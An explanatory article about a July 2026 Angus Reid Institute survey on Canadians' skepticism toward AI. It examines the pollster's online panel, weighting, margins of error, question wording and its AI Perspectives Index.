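# The July 2026 Angus Reid survey on Canadians' skepticism about AI

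## The survey, the pollster and the main result

The July 2026 Angus Reid survey on artificial intelligence (AI) is an opinion poll of Canadian adults by the Angus Reid Institute, a non-profit polling foundation. The Newfoundland radio station VOCM reported in *Majority of Canadians Asked in Recent Survey Skeptical of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a majority of respondents are "deeply skeptical" of AI's long-term impacts. Yet the share of Canadians who said they use AI several times a day had risen from 10 to 16 per cent in under nine months.

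The Institute also asked whether people seek out AI or only encounter it in apps and programs, and how much they know about it. Other questions covered inequality, who has the opportunity to benefit, how relying on AI affects critical thinking and problem-solving, and how hard it is to tell real content from AI-generated content.

### The release and the coverage

The Chinese-language Canadian news site 华侨网 covered the survey data on 9 July in *人工智能使用量持续增长* (2026) ("AI use keeps growing"), and VOCM did so on 10 July. VOCM referred only to an "Angus Reid survey", which could mean either of two organizations, but 华侨网 named the non-profit Angus Reid Institute.

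The two outlets agree on every figure they share, so both probably worked from the Institute's own text. VOCM put "deeply skeptical" in quotation marks, which suggests that the words are the Institute's, while 华侨网 said only that Canadians are skeptical rather than enthusiastic. 华侨网 also reported that most respondents know at least something about AI and its applications, and inferred that their doubt does not come from unfamiliarity. VOCM more carefully claimed that familiarity "does not necessarily ease concern", which is about as much as the finding supports. People who know "at least something" about AI may still know very little, and a single poll cannot show where their doubt came from.

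Neither outlet reports the sample size, survey dates, question wording or percentage of respondents who were "deeply skeptical", so the size of the majority is unclear from their coverage.

The word "deeply" may be too strong. A month earlier, the Institute's release *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) had similarly described the "deep skepticism most Canadians maintain toward AI". That phrase was the Institute's own comment on a question about whether the federal government should actively adopt AI or be cautious about it, to which 70 per cent answered caution. The same survey measured skepticism more directly by asking whether people agreed that "AI is a force for good in society". Nearly three-quarters of those asked rejected the statement, but only 21 per cent strongly disagreed, while 52 per cent simply disagreed.

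The July phrase could also have come from the AI Perspectives Index, which the Institute introduced in *Artificial intelligence, real concerns* (2025). The index sorts Canadians into four groups by their answers to a set of positive and negative statements about AI. In October 2025, it classed 34 per cent as "Pessimistic Skeptics" and 23 per cent as "Alarmed Critics", a total of 57 per cent. The July majority may be these two groups combined, if the Institute ran the index again and got similar results, but this is a guess. In either case, "deeply skeptical" would be the pollster's description of a pattern in the answers, not an answer that people gave.

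### The Institute and the Group

Angus Reid, a pollster and sociologist, founded the Angus Reid Institute in October 2014. It is a registered charity in Canada and describes itself as non-partisan. According to *About the Institute*, its money comes from an initial endowment by the Reid family and from project funding by other non-profits and "selected partners in Canada". The Institute says it does not publish polls to press governments to change or keep a law, and it bars employees from working on election campaigns in their professional capacity.

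Some of the Institute's projects have outside backers, but it commissioned and paid for its AI studies of October 2025 and May 2026 itself. Journalists covering the July survey did not report who paid for it. The Institute likely did, since it had paid for the earlier two.

The Angus Reid Group is a business. Angus Reid Group's *About Us* presents it as a "full-service market research and data services provider" whose work runs from brand positioning to opinion research, with clients in fields such as banking, gaming and government. The firm now often goes by "Angus Reid" alone, which does not help anyone trying to work out who published what. (An earlier Angus Reid Group, founded in Winnipeg in 1979, was a different company again. The research firm Ipsos bought it in 2000.)

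The two organizations are closely linked. The Group's *Our Leadership* lists Angus Reid as chair of its board, which also includes Andrew and Jennifer Reid. Both organizations also use the Angus Reid Forum, an online panel of people who have agreed to answer surveys. In *How we poll*, the Angus Reid Institute says that the Forum and the Institute are "separate entities". The Forum calls the Institute a "sister organization" on its *News* page, and its *About* page carries a message from its chairman, Angus Reid. Companies can use the panel too, and the payroll firm Borderless AI surveyed Forum members in April 2026.

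Because the Institute and the Group are connected, their findings are not independent checks on each other. The connection is not a reason to think that the Institute distorts its results. The Group openly sells research to companies while the Institute, its charitable sister, publishes polls on public questions, and the Institute discloses its methods in more detail than many pollsters do.

### The series of AI studies

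The July survey was the latest in a run of Angus Reid studies on AI. The Institute published the first on 20 November 2025. The Group followed with a tracking study, Angus Reid's *Canadians & AI* (2026), based on answers from February. On 2 June 2026 the Institute released its survey on regulation and data centres, timed for the week Ottawa was due to present a national AI strategy. By mid-June, news reports had covered another Institute release, on AI at work, including Travel Industry Today's *NO REAL IMPACT* and one by the Western Standard. The reports give neither field dates nor a sample size.

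| Publisher | Main subject | Answers collected | Published | Adults asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | Use of AI and attitudes to it | 24–29 October 2025 | 20 November 2025 | 2,028 |
| Group | Use, knowledge and attitudes | 11–18 February 2026 | March 2026 | 2,020 |
| Institute | Regulation, jobs, data centres | 7–11 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 1,803 |
| Institute | AI in the workplace | Not in the coverage | By mid-June 2026 | Not in the coverage |
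| Institute | Long-term impacts, inequality, use | Not in the coverage | July 2026 | Not in the coverage |

VOCM and 华侨网 both reported in July that frequent use has risen since November. The Institute published its first study in November, but it surveyed the respondents on 24–29 October. If the July respondents answered shortly before the release, the comparison covers somewhat more than eight months.

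The Institute's October survey, in the first row of the table, is almost certainly the same survey as the October wave of the Group's tracking study, published separately by the two organizations. Angus Reid's *Canadians & AI* web page says the Group's wave ran on 24–29 October 2025 and surveyed 2,028 people, the same dates and sample size as the Institute's. The results also match. In the Institute's study, 31 per cent agreed that AI will make life easier for everyone, and the Group reported 35 per cent in February, up four points from October. Google's chatbot Gemini had reached 40 per cent of AI users in the Institute's study, and the Group reported 47 per cent in February among people who use AI for personal purposes, up seven points. Treating the Institute's October figures and the Group's October baseline as two polls in agreement would therefore count one poll twice.

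### What respondents take "AI" to mean

In February, the Group asked people about their use of "an AI platform where you enter a query or prompt", with ChatGPT as the example. That wording limits the question to chatbots and similar tools. The surveys' statements about society, such as "AI is a force for good in society", don't define AI, so each respondent has to decide what the term covers.

Many Canadians probably think of ChatGPT when they think of AI. Among those who had used AI for personal purposes in the three months before the February survey, 71 per cent had used ChatGPT, 47 per cent Gemini, and 20 per cent each Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot. Of these users, 57 per cent said they use AI in "very basic ways". Among all Canadians, only 15 per cent called themselves very familiar with AI, while 63 per cent had a general understanding but did not follow the subject closely, and 22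 per cent knew little more than that AI exists. The previous November, the Institute had concluded that AI remained "somewhat of a vague notion" for most Canadians.

The July survey covered a wider range of contact with AI, from active use, such as typing a request to ChatGPT or Claude, to passive exposure, where people encounter AI output in search results, apps, customer service or the media without asking for it. 华侨网 reported that some respondents were not sure whether they use AI at all. Christian Bourque of the polling firm Leger described the same problem when discussing an earlier poll, infonews.ca reported. He gave the example of a website chatbot that introduces itself as Dave to a customer, who might never realize that Dave is not a person.

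Two people who both doubt AI's long-term impacts may be judging different things. One might be thinking of a chatbot that helps with recipes, the other of fake videos in a news feed or a data centre planned nearby. The July result measures attitudes to all of these together, so it does not show what Canadians think of chatbots alone, and still less what they think of the most advanced systems, which few respondents follow closely.

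### Skepticism, fear, distrust and opposition

In the July result, skepticism means doubt that AI's long-term effects on society will be good. People can have this doubt and still use AI every day. Eliopoulos explains in *AI Is Everywhere in Daily Life*, an article for the Group, that AI saves people time and simplifies their decisions, while its risks to society seem harder to control.

Fear of AI goes further than skepticism. Someone who expects AI to enrich the already rich and fill the internet with rubbish is a skeptic, but may still find a threat to humanity far-fetched. Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025) asked whether AI is a threat or an opportunity for humanity. The Angus Reid Group asked people whether they worry that advanced AI could act against human values in their lifetime.

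Distrust is doubt about whether a particular answer or product is reliable, and it varies a good deal with the subject. In October 2025 the Angus Reid Institute found that most Canadians trusted AI for information on products and travel but not on health or current events. Distinguishing distrust from skepticism also helps explain an apparent contradiction in the Group's own reports. Eliopoulos warns that more use "should not be interpreted as increased trust". Yet a second Angus Reid report from the same February survey, also titled *Canadians & AI*, has the heading "AI Trust Increases with Usage Frequency". It reports that 54 per cent of Canadians trust AI-generated information, and that 77 per cent of people who use AI at least weekly trust AI platforms. Both can be right if "trust" can mean either confidence in what the tools say or an expectation that AI will be good for the country.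 Frequent users have more of the first, perhaps because people who lack it give up on the tools, but they may not have more of the second.

The Angus Reid Institute found in May 2026 that 68 per cent of Canadians said they would oppose a large AI data centre within a few blocks of their home. In the same survey, 46 per cent said Canada needs its own AI infrastructure to keep digital services under Canadian control, so some people must hold both views. Someone can object to a data centre's power demand without having any opinion about AI's long-term effects. The Institute blurs this distinction when it describes caution about government use of AI as "deep skepticism", since a person can want Ottawa to go slowly with AI in public services and still expect the technology to do a lot of good.

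The everyday meaning of "skeptical" is also ambiguous, since it covers both people who think AI is powerful and harmful and people who think it is overrated. The second view is common at work. Of the Canadian workers who had used AI in their jobs, 49 per cent said it had made no difference to their productivity and 38 per cent reported a boost, according to Travel Industry Today. In the workplace survey, 54 per cent of workers said they expected both good and bad effects from further adoption. Only 17 per cent expected the effect on their own workplace to be profoundly negative, and 11 per cent thought it would be more positive than not.

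## How respondents are chosen and how precise the figures are

The Institute polls only through the Angus Reid Forum, so everyone who answered the July survey had already signed up to take surveys online. Well under one per cent of Canadian adults are members of the Forum. The Institute draws a random sample of these members and weights their answers so that the sample resembles the country's population.

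### Joining the panel

According to the Angus Reid Institute, the Forum recruits members through banner ads on a wide range of websites and through partnerships with charities and other non-governmental organizations. It also occasionally recruits through "quick polls", unscientific website polls whose results it never publishes. New members confirm that they want to join and fill in a profile with details such as age, gender and where they live.

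Any adult in Canada or the United States with internet access can join the Angus Reid Forum. These adults make up more than 95 per cent of the population, according to the Forum's *Methodology*. Members who complete surveys earn points, which they exchange for modest rewards.

Published figures for the size of the panel vary, possibly because it has grown. ACGC's *Global Poverty Fact Sheet Methodology Overview* (2023), which describes a survey of Albertans, gives the Forum's membership as over 90,000. Shachi Kurl, the Institute's president, told a House of Commons committee that the panel had about 130,000 to 140,000 Canadians, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Angus Reid's *Motivational Pathways* advertises more than 250,000 members in Canada and the United States combined.

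### Drawing a sample

For each survey, the Institute draws up a "balanced sample matrix", a plan of how many people it needs from each part of the population. It then picks Forum members at random to meet those numbers and emails them an invitation. Members have to log in to answer, so outsiders cannot flood the survey with responses as they can with a poll on a news site.

When more panel members qualify than a survey needs, the Angus Reid Forum considers how recently they took part, whether they have answered questions on the topic before, and how good their past answers were. The draw is therefore not purely random, even within the panel. Most surveys stay open for one to five days.

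Many of the people invited never answer. The Institute's AI releases do not give a participation rate, but Canada's immigration department reported that 10.28 per cent of people randomly drawn from the panel of another Canadian pollster, Leger, took part in November 2023 (IRCC, 2024). If the Forum's rate is similar, about nine in ten invited members are missing from the results. The Institute says it abandoned telephone polls partly because their response rates were about as low, at under ten per cent.

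### Weighting the answers

After the survey closes, the Institute weights the answers by region, gender, age, household income and education to match the census. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

The Institute's May 2026 survey on AI regulation, for example, has charts that divide its 1,680 respondents by region. The table below estimates the population's regional split using the weighted counts from a July survey by Leger (2026), which should be close to the census.

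| Region | Respondents | Share of sample | Share of adults | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 474 | 28.2% | 38.7% | 1.37 |
| Manitoba and Saskatchewan | 229 | 13.6% | 6.4% | 0.47 |
| Rest of Canada | 977 | 58.2% | 54.8% | 0.94 |

Each respondent from Ontario counts as 1.37 people, and each respondent from Manitoba or Saskatchewan counts as about half a person. The Institute probably interviewed extra people in the smaller provinces so that it could report on them separately.

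Weighting by region moves the national figure for opposition to a nearby data centre by only about a third of a percentage point, because opposition was 71 per cent in Ontario and close to that in most other regions. Weighting matters more when groups differ sharply, as education groups do in their use of AI. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of workers with a bachelor's degree or higher had used generative AI in the previous 12 months, against 7 per cent of those with a high school diploma or less. A panel with too many graduates would overstate AI use unless the pollster weighted by education.

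Weighting makes a sample less precise than an unweighted one of the same size, because some people count for more than others. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, that is 1,680² ÷ 1,813, or about 1,560, so the 1,680 weighted answers are about as precise as 1,560 unweighted ones. Weighting by age, gender, income and education as well would usually lower the number further, but the Institute does not publish its effective sample sizes.

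### Why the margin of error is "for comparison purposes only"

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A Canadian who never joined the Forum has no chance of appearing in an Institute survey, and the chance is unknown even for members because nobody knows how likely any given person was to see the ad and sign up. The Forum calls its method "non-probability sampling", and Kurl told the committee that members "self-select into the panel".

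The Angus Reid Institute says that it invites a random portion of its online panel to each poll, and that critics who say online panels do not allow random selection wrongly assume every member answers every poll. Random invitations make it hard for AI enthusiasts, or people who hate AI, to crowd into a survey on AI. But the sample is still drawn only from the panel, so if people who join differ from people who don't, the sample will differ from the country in the same way.

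Some online panels don't let people sign themselves up. The research organization Epoch AI (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults about AI in March through the polling firm Ipsos, which recruits its panel from a random sample of addresses. People can still refuse to join, and Epoch AI claims only that this kind of sampling "reduces self-selection bias".

A major argument for polling was once that it avoided self-selection. A guide to polls from the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (2023) quotes a political scientist who argued in a 1995 address that surveys give a fairer picture of the public than political participation does, because people who participate in politics have selected themselves. Survey panels that anyone can join bring back some of this self-selection.

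Leger states in the method note to its *AI Data Centers* (2026) that a margin of error "cannot be associated with a non-probability sample", then gives the margin for a probability sample of the same size. The Institute's phrase "for comparison purposes only" means the same thing. The printed margin covers only random sampling error, not error from who joined the panel, who ignored the invitation or how the questions were worded.

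### Calculating the margin

For a percentage p and a sample of n people, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the figure would vary from one random sample to the next. About 19 in 20 samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. Pollsters usually set p at 0.5, which produces the widest margin. For the 2,028 people who answered in October 2025, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/2,028) = 0.0218, or about 2.2 percentage points.

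Angus Reid, the commercial group, reported a margin of error of 2.2 points for that sample. The Angus Reid Institute reported 1.5 points for the same respondents. That figure is too small, because a margin of 1.5 points would require about 4,270 respondents. The Institute runs political polls of roughly that size, so the 1.5 figure may be left over from the method note of one of them.

For the May 2026 survey, the Angus Reid Institute gives 1,803 respondents in the text of its release and 1,680 in the charts, without explaining the difference. The seven regional counts add up to 1,680, so the charts do not leave out a region.

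Two political releases from the following week show that the Angus Reid Institute reuses its method notes. *Federal Politics* (2026) gives 1,803 respondents in its note, the same number as the AI survey, but 4,237 in its charts. *Premiers' Performance* (2026) has two versions. One gives the AI survey's dates, 7–11 May, and its 1,803 respondents, while the other gives 7–11 June and 4,076 respondents. The figure of 4,076 must be about right, because the provincial counts in both versions add up to 4,015 without Prince Edward Island, which the Institute does not report separately.

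The 1,803 in the AI release could likewise have come from another survey. But that release was the earliest of the three, so 1,803 may be its true total, reused by mistake in the later ones. In that case, the missing 123 people could be respondents whose answers the Forum discarded as poor, or people who did not get the AI questions. They would make up 7 per cent of the sample, while the company advertises that it discards 4 per cent. The difference hardly affects precision. The margin of error is 2.3 points with 1,803 respondents, 2.4 with 1,680, and 2.5 at the effective size of 1,560 from the weighting example.

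Margins of error grow quickly as groups get smaller. In the May charts, the margin is 9 points for the 119 people from Saskatchewan, 5.5 points for the 323 people with household incomes under $50,000, and 8.4 points for the 135 with incomes of $200,000 or more. The July finding that richer Canadians are more likely to use AI prompting tools probably rests on groups of about this size, so the gap between income groups would have to be large, rather than a few points, to be convincing.

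### Testing the July results

The July sample size has to be assumed, and 1,800 is a reasonable guess because the Angus Reid Institute (2026) surveyed 1,770 people in another poll that month, on voting intentions. The overall margin of error would then be 2.3 points, so the 56 per cent who told the Institute that AI is more likely to create inequality would still be a majority at the bottom of the range, just under 54 per cent. The "deeply skeptical" majority is harder to judge without its percentage, which would have to be about 53 per cent or more for sampling error not to put the majority in doubt.

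For the rise in people using AI several times a day, the test has to combine the uncertainty in both surveys. With 10 per cent of 2,028 people in October and 16 per cent of an assumed 1,800 in July, the margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/2,028 + 0.16 × 0.84/1,800) = 0.021

or about 2.1 points. The rise of 6 points is nearly three times that, so chance in sampling is a very poor explanation for it. The range runs from about 4 to 8 points.

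The guess about sample size matters little, because a 6-point rise would fall outside the margin of error even if the July sample had only about 150 people. Weighting doesn't make chance a plausible explanation either. If it cut the effective size of both samples by a third, the margin would rise only to 2.6 points. Rounding could mean that the unrounded gap between the two figures is closer to 5 points than 6, but that is still well outside the margin.

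Smaller changes are less certain. In the Group's tracking study, the share of Canadians using AI at all rose from 68 per cent in October to 70 per cent in February. The margin of error on that difference is 2.8 points, so the Group was right to describe overall use as stable. Agreement that AI will make life easier rose 4 points over the same period, a large enough change for the Group to mark it as significant.

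The test assumes that the 10 and 16 per cent figures come from the same question. The Group's chart appears to show 14 per cent of the October respondents using AI several times a day, probably because it adds use at work to personal use. VOCM described the July figures as personal use. If the July question had covered work as well, the fair comparison would be 14 to 16 per cent, a change within the margin of error. The Institute presumably compared the same kind of use in both surveys, but its questionnaire would show whether it did.

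### How far online panels miss

The best way to check a panel's accuracy is to ask its members questions whose answers are already known, usually from large government surveys. The Pew Research Center did this in the United States in 2023, comparing online panels that anyone can join with ones that recruit at random. Across 28 benchmarks, estimates from the open panels were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the randomly recruited panels.

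These were American panels, and the Forum may be more or less accurate. As a rough guide, an error of 5.8 points, more than twice the sampling margin for a poll of 1,800, would lower the 56 per cent on inequality to about 50. The 68 per cent who rejected the idea that everyone has the same opportunity to benefit from AI would still be a clear majority.

Election results are one way to check the accuracy of web polls. A speaker at the Canada School of Public Service, the federal government's training school, said that most of the polls that did poorly in a recent American election were web polls. But in Canada's 2019 election, web polls and the other two methods produced about the same forecast. The speaker attributed the difference to experience, saying that at most 10 to 12 pollsters do this kind of work in Canada, while the United States had 53, including 20 that had conducted only one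 poll. Many of the American firms also bought their samples from the same suppliers, so their polls shared any faults in those samples.

The record of Canadian election polls is reassuring about pollsters' skill, but less so about the accuracy of polls on AI. Election pollsters can weight by how people voted last time, and they can soon compare their figures with the result to see where they went wrong. Surveys of skepticism about AI can't be checked this way, because nobody counts how many Canadians are skeptical.

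Pollsters who use panels reply that the alternatives no longer work well. The Institute points out that Pew's telephone response rate had fallen to six per cent by 2018, which led Pew to move online too. With so few people answering, a telephone poll also depends heavily on weighting, even if it calls people at random. But Pew recruits its online panel from random addresses, so its move supports interviewing people online more than it supports letting anyone sign up. The Forum argues more modestly that "every method has limits" and that what matters is how pollsters deal with them.

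### Do panel members use AI more than other people?

Members of the Angus Reid Forum probably differ at least a little from other Canadians. They all use the internet, and most joined after seeing an online ad and are happy to fill in online forms. Weighting by age and education removes part of the difference, but it cannot correct for how people of the same age and education feel about computers and online surveys, because the census does not record this.

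The many Canadians who are online but would never join a panel are a larger source of uncertainty than those with no internet access. If 5 per cent of adults have no internet access and none of them use AI several times a day, the share of all adults who do would be about 15 per cent, rather than the 16 per cent found in July.

Official statistics do not yet settle the question. Statistics Canada found that the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 17 per cent in September 2024 to 30 per cent in July 2025, but the Forum surveys covered a different period and a wider range of uses. Asking Forum members Statistics Canada's exact question would be a better test.

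Results differ somewhat between panels. *AI and Chat Use* (Jedwab and Cukier, 2026) reported on a web survey of 1,700 Canadians, of whom 19 per cent used AI daily and 28 per cent never used it. In the Group's February survey, 24 per cent used AI at least daily and 30 per cent had not used it in the past three months. The 5-point gap in daily use is larger than sampling error would explain, but the questions differed, and Jedwab and Cukier added 200 people with an immigrant background to their sample. It isn't possible to tell from these two surveys which figure is more accurate.

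Members might also let a chatbot answer for them, which is a growing worry for online surveys generally. The Forum says it screens its data for bots and "AI-enabled manipulation".

If Forum members use AI more than other Canadians, this skews the 16 per cent figure more than the rise since October, because the October sample came from the same panel and probably had a similar skew.

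## How question wording changes the share who sound skeptical

Even a sample that matched the country perfectly would produce different results depending on the answer choices. The Angus Reid Institute asked Canadians about AI and jobs twice in less than seven months, and a reader who saw only the main figures might think much of the worry had gone away.

### Two questions about jobs

In October 2025, 86 per cent of respondents expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs and 14 per cent expected a net gain. In May 2026, the Angus Reid Institute found that 45 per cent expected AI to significantly reduce the number of available jobs over the next ten years or so, while 3 per cent expected a significant increase. White-collar workers, blue-collar and service workers, and retired people gave similar answers.

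The October percentages add up to 100, so no share is left for people who were undecided or who expected losses and gains to balance. In May, people could also say that the impact would be mixed, that there would be little or none, or that they were not sure. Forty-one per cent chose the mixed answer, and about 11 per cent chose one of the other two.

Suppose someone expects AI to eliminate 300,000 Canadian jobs and create 200,000. In October that person belonged with the 86 per cent, because that is a net loss. In May the same forecast fitted the answer "mixed impact, with some job losses and some job gains". People who expected a small net loss also had a reason to switch, because the only loss option in May described a significant loss.

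The two results could even occur without anyone having changed their mind. In October, 45 per cent expected significant losses and 41 per cent expected a mixture, which adds up to the same 86 per cent as in May and leaves about 14 per cent for the remaining answers. The match is probably a coincidence, because otherwise everyone who was unsure in May would have to have chosen job creation in October. But it shows that the share could drop from 86 to 45 per cent without any fall in worry.

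Comparing the polls another way makes worry appear to rise. Of the people in May who chose either significant losses or significant gains, 94 per cent chose losses, up from 86 per cent in October. That comparison is no better, because the mixed answer probably drew people with mild views out of this group.

The Institute would have to repeat the question word for word to measure a real change. The commercial Angus Reid Group did repeat some of its other statements. In both October and February, 95 per cent agreed that AI-generated misinformation will become one of the biggest challenges facing society. An article by the Angus Reid Group describes concern about AI's long-term impact as "largely unchanged". These findings are not about jobs, but they do not suggest that Canadians were becoming less worried about AI over the winter.

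Pollsters can also measure the effect of wording directly, by giving two versions of a question to random halves of a sample at the same time. Any gap larger than chance would explain must then come from the questions. The questionnaire in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025), for a survey of Americans about AI, randomly assigns each person to one of two forms. The Institute asked its two job questions to different people at different times, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap comes from the wording.

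### The tendency to agree

Many of the highest figures in AI surveys come from questions that ask people whether they agree or disagree with a statement. Some people tend to agree with almost any statement, perhaps out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought.

The American survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested this in the 1970s and described the results in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They gave one random group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and 60 per cent agreed. Another group got the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame, and 57 per cent agreed. The two figures add up to 117 per cent, so at least about 17 per cent of people would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

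It is sometimes reasonable to agree with two contrasting statements about AI. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 Americans, 69.5 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 per cent agreed that it will have valuable ones. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, and they may well be right. If the survey had included only the statement about harm, readers would have learned that seven in ten Americans expect unintended harm, but not that half expect unintended benefits.

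In the Group's February survey, 95 per cent agreed with the negative statement about misinformation, 88 per cent agreed that AI will make people too dependent on technology, and 86 per cent worried that advanced AI could act against human values in their lifetime. The word "could" makes the last statement easy to accept. If 17 points of each figure came from people who agree with anything, the true figures would be 78, 71 and 69 per cent. This correction is crude, because the 17 points come from a question about crime asked half a century ago, but it suggests that the tendency to agree could turn a large majority into near-unanimity without creating the majority.

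The same tendency to agree makes people sound more hopeful than they are when a statement is positive. In October, 69 per cent disagreed that AI will make life easier for everyone. That tendency can't explain their answers, so they are better evidence of doubt than agreement with a warning would be. But the words "for everyone" mean that someone who thinks AI will make life easier for most people, but not for those who lose their jobs, should also disagree.

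The Institute avoided the problem in parts of its May survey by asking which of two opposing statements came closer to a person's view. This gives people who tend to agree with statements nothing obvious to agree with, but the pollster still has to choose the two statements. On regulation, people could choose heavy regulation of AI even if it slows development, self-regulation by technology companies, or "not sure". Anyone who wanted light regulation had to pick one of these three answers.

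### Leaving out "not sure"

Schuman and Presser also tested the effect of offering a "no opinion" answer. They asked people whether they agreed that the Russian leaders were basically trying to get along with America. Without a "no opinion" answer, 50 per cent agreed, 35 per cent disagreed, and 15 per cent volunteered that they didn't know. When the researchers offered "no opinion" to another group, 38 per cent chose it, 39 per cent agreed, and 23 per cent disagreed.

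About six in ten of those who gave an opinion agreed in both versions, but half the public seemed to trust the Russians' intentions in one version and fewer than two-fifths did in the other. A pollster who leaves out "not sure" can therefore report a majority that would disappear if people could easily decline to give an opinion.

A "don't know" option matters more in online surveys because there is no interviewer to hear a person say "I don't know". Without that option, people have to choose a side or, if the survey allows it, skip the question. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) includes people who skip a question online in its "No answer" category. The Institute's charts of agreement and disagreement have no such category.

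Many people chose "not sure" where the Institute offered it in May. Asked whether large AI data centres are good or bad for Canada's ability to compete in AI and technology, 42 per cent were unsure, 38 per cent said good and 20 per cent said bad. Without the unsure group, the share saying "good" would be 66 per cent. Leaving out "not sure" can therefore exaggerate support for AI as well as skepticism.

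In May, 73 per cent rejected the statement "AI is a force for good in society". Respondents could strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree. The Institute's chart shows that 25 per cent chose "agree", which leaves about 2 per cent for "strongly agree".

Leger's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier Canadian poll on nearly the same subject, had a very different result. In August 2025, 34 per cent of respondents said AI is good for society, 36 per cent said it is harmful, and 31 per cent were unsure. The lack of a "not sure" option in the Institute's survey cannot explain all of the difference. Even if everyone who was unsure in Leger's poll had chosen the negative side, that share would have reached only 67 per cent.

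The other likely reason is that people who think AI does about as much good as harm can disagree that "AI is a force for good" but have no reason to call it harmful. Opinion may also have worsened between August and May, and the two pollsters use different panels. A smaller difference appears within the Forum itself. About one in three Canadians in the Angus Reid Group's tracking study saw AI as a positive force in society, compared with about 27 per cent who agreed in May that it is a force for good.

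Some pollsters also offer a neutral answer. Verasight's *Americans are split on AI's growing role in society* (2025) asked 1,500 Americans how they felt about AI's growing role. Thirty-six per cent were optimistic, 34 per cent pessimistic and 26 per cent neutral. Only 3 per cent said they were not sure, probably because most undecided people chose "neutral".

The table compares the Canadian results. The last column makes most of the difference to how skeptical the public sounds.

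| Question | Pollster and date | Negative | Positive | Neither side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net effect of AI on jobs | Angus Reid Institute, October 2025 | 86% | 14% | None shown |
| Effect on jobs over ten years or so | Angus Reid Institute, May 2026 | 45% | 3% | 41% mixed, about 11% other |
| AI will make life easier for everyone | Angus Reid Institute, October 2025 | 69% | 31% | None shown |
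| AI is a force for good in society | Angus Reid Institute, May 2026 | 73% | About 27% | None shown |
| AI is good or harmful for society | Leger, August 2025 | 36% | 34% | 31% unsure |
| Data centres and Canada's ability to compete | Angus Reid Institute, May 2026 | 20% | 38% | 42% not sure |

Some people choose "not sure" to save effort even though they lean one way, and leaving that option out can reveal the lean. This works better for familiar subjects than for AI. More than a fifth of Canadians say they know little about AI beyond the fact that it exists, and many of them may be making up their minds on the spot.

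### The order of the questions

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In the best-known experiment, from 1948, the researchers Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send home the news as they saw it, and 37 per cent said yes. When this question came after one about whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters, 73 per cent said yes.

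People who had just called for freedom for American reporters would have looked unfair if they refused it to the other side's reporters. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got 55 and 75 per cent, a smaller but still large gap.

Surveys about AI rarely contain two questions that so plainly call for consistent answers, so their order effects are probably smaller, though they could still matter. People who have just answered questions about fake news, lost jobs and electricity demand have several reasons fresh in mind to deny that AI is a force for good, while people who have just said they use it for recipes, travel plans and help with repairs have reasons to say that it is.

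Pollsters can reduce order effects by asking the general question before the specific ones and by shuffling the list of statements for each person. Shuffling helps less if most of the statements are negative, because people will still read a run of warnings. The Institute's releases group results by theme, which may not be the order in which people answered, and do not mention shuffling. An order effect would also be hard to detect in the results because it would look like real opinion.

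### How the AI Perspectives Index sorts people

The Institute's AI Perspectives Index does not depend on any one statement, because it combines each person's answers to several, some positive and some negative, into a score. In October 2025 its four groups were:

- AI Optimists, 11 per cent, who see AI as a force for good and trust it far more than others do.
- Cautious Users, 32 per cent, who score negatively but are more likely than the more skeptical groups to see benefits and to use AI.
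- Pessimistic Skeptics, 34 per cent, who also score negatively.
- Alarmed Critics, 23 per cent, who are close to unanimous that the costs will far outweigh the benefits.

The Institute's release describes the groups, but the full list of statements and the scoring are on a separate page. The descriptions suggest that the statements cover jobs, misinformation, energy use, privacy, trust, and whether AI is a force for good. They don't include the points for each answer or the cutoffs between groups, both of which affect the size of each group.

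Suppose a pollster scores people's views of AI using four positive statements and six negative ones, adding a point for each hopeful answer and subtracting one for each worried answer. Someone who agrees with all ten scores minus 2, which counts as skeptical. With five statements of each kind, the same person would score zero. A tendency to agree with statements therefore skews the score unless the list is balanced.

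Statements that almost everyone accepts can also lower scores while doing little to separate optimists from critics. If the index includes the statement about misinformation, which 95 per cent agreed with, nearly everyone loses a point. The Institute notes that even AI Optimists agree about "key concerns like misinformation and privacy". With enough statements like these, Canadians whose hopes and worries balance would normally score below zero rather than at zero.

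The share of skeptics depends on which groups count. Counting Cautious Users as skeptics, because they also score negatively, raises the share from 57 to 89 per cent. But 89 per cent may overstate the share of people with negative scores. If the Institute means that Cautious Users score negatively on average, some of them could score above zero.

The lower figure, 57 per cent, is the better estimate of skepticism. The higher one includes Cautious Users, who are more willing than the two gloomier groups to adopt AI at work, and a label that covered nine in ten Canadians would hardly distinguish anyone. About three-quarters of the remaining 43 per cent are Cautious Users, so reports that 57 per cent are skeptical should not imply that the rest are enthusiastic.

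"Deeply skeptical" is stronger than "skeptical", and only the Alarmed Critics, at 23 per cent, clearly fit it. Whether most Canadians do depends on how deep the Pessimistic Skeptics' doubts are, and the group's name and size aren't enough to tell.

### What "deeply skeptical" rests on in July

None of the July percentages in the news coverage measures doubt about AI's long-term impacts in general. Of the four attitude figures VOCM reported, the two majorities, 56 and 68 per cent, concern inequality, and the two below half concern worry about thinking skills and telling real content from fake. The "deeply skeptical" majority must therefore come from another question, an index, or the Institute's own summary of several answers.

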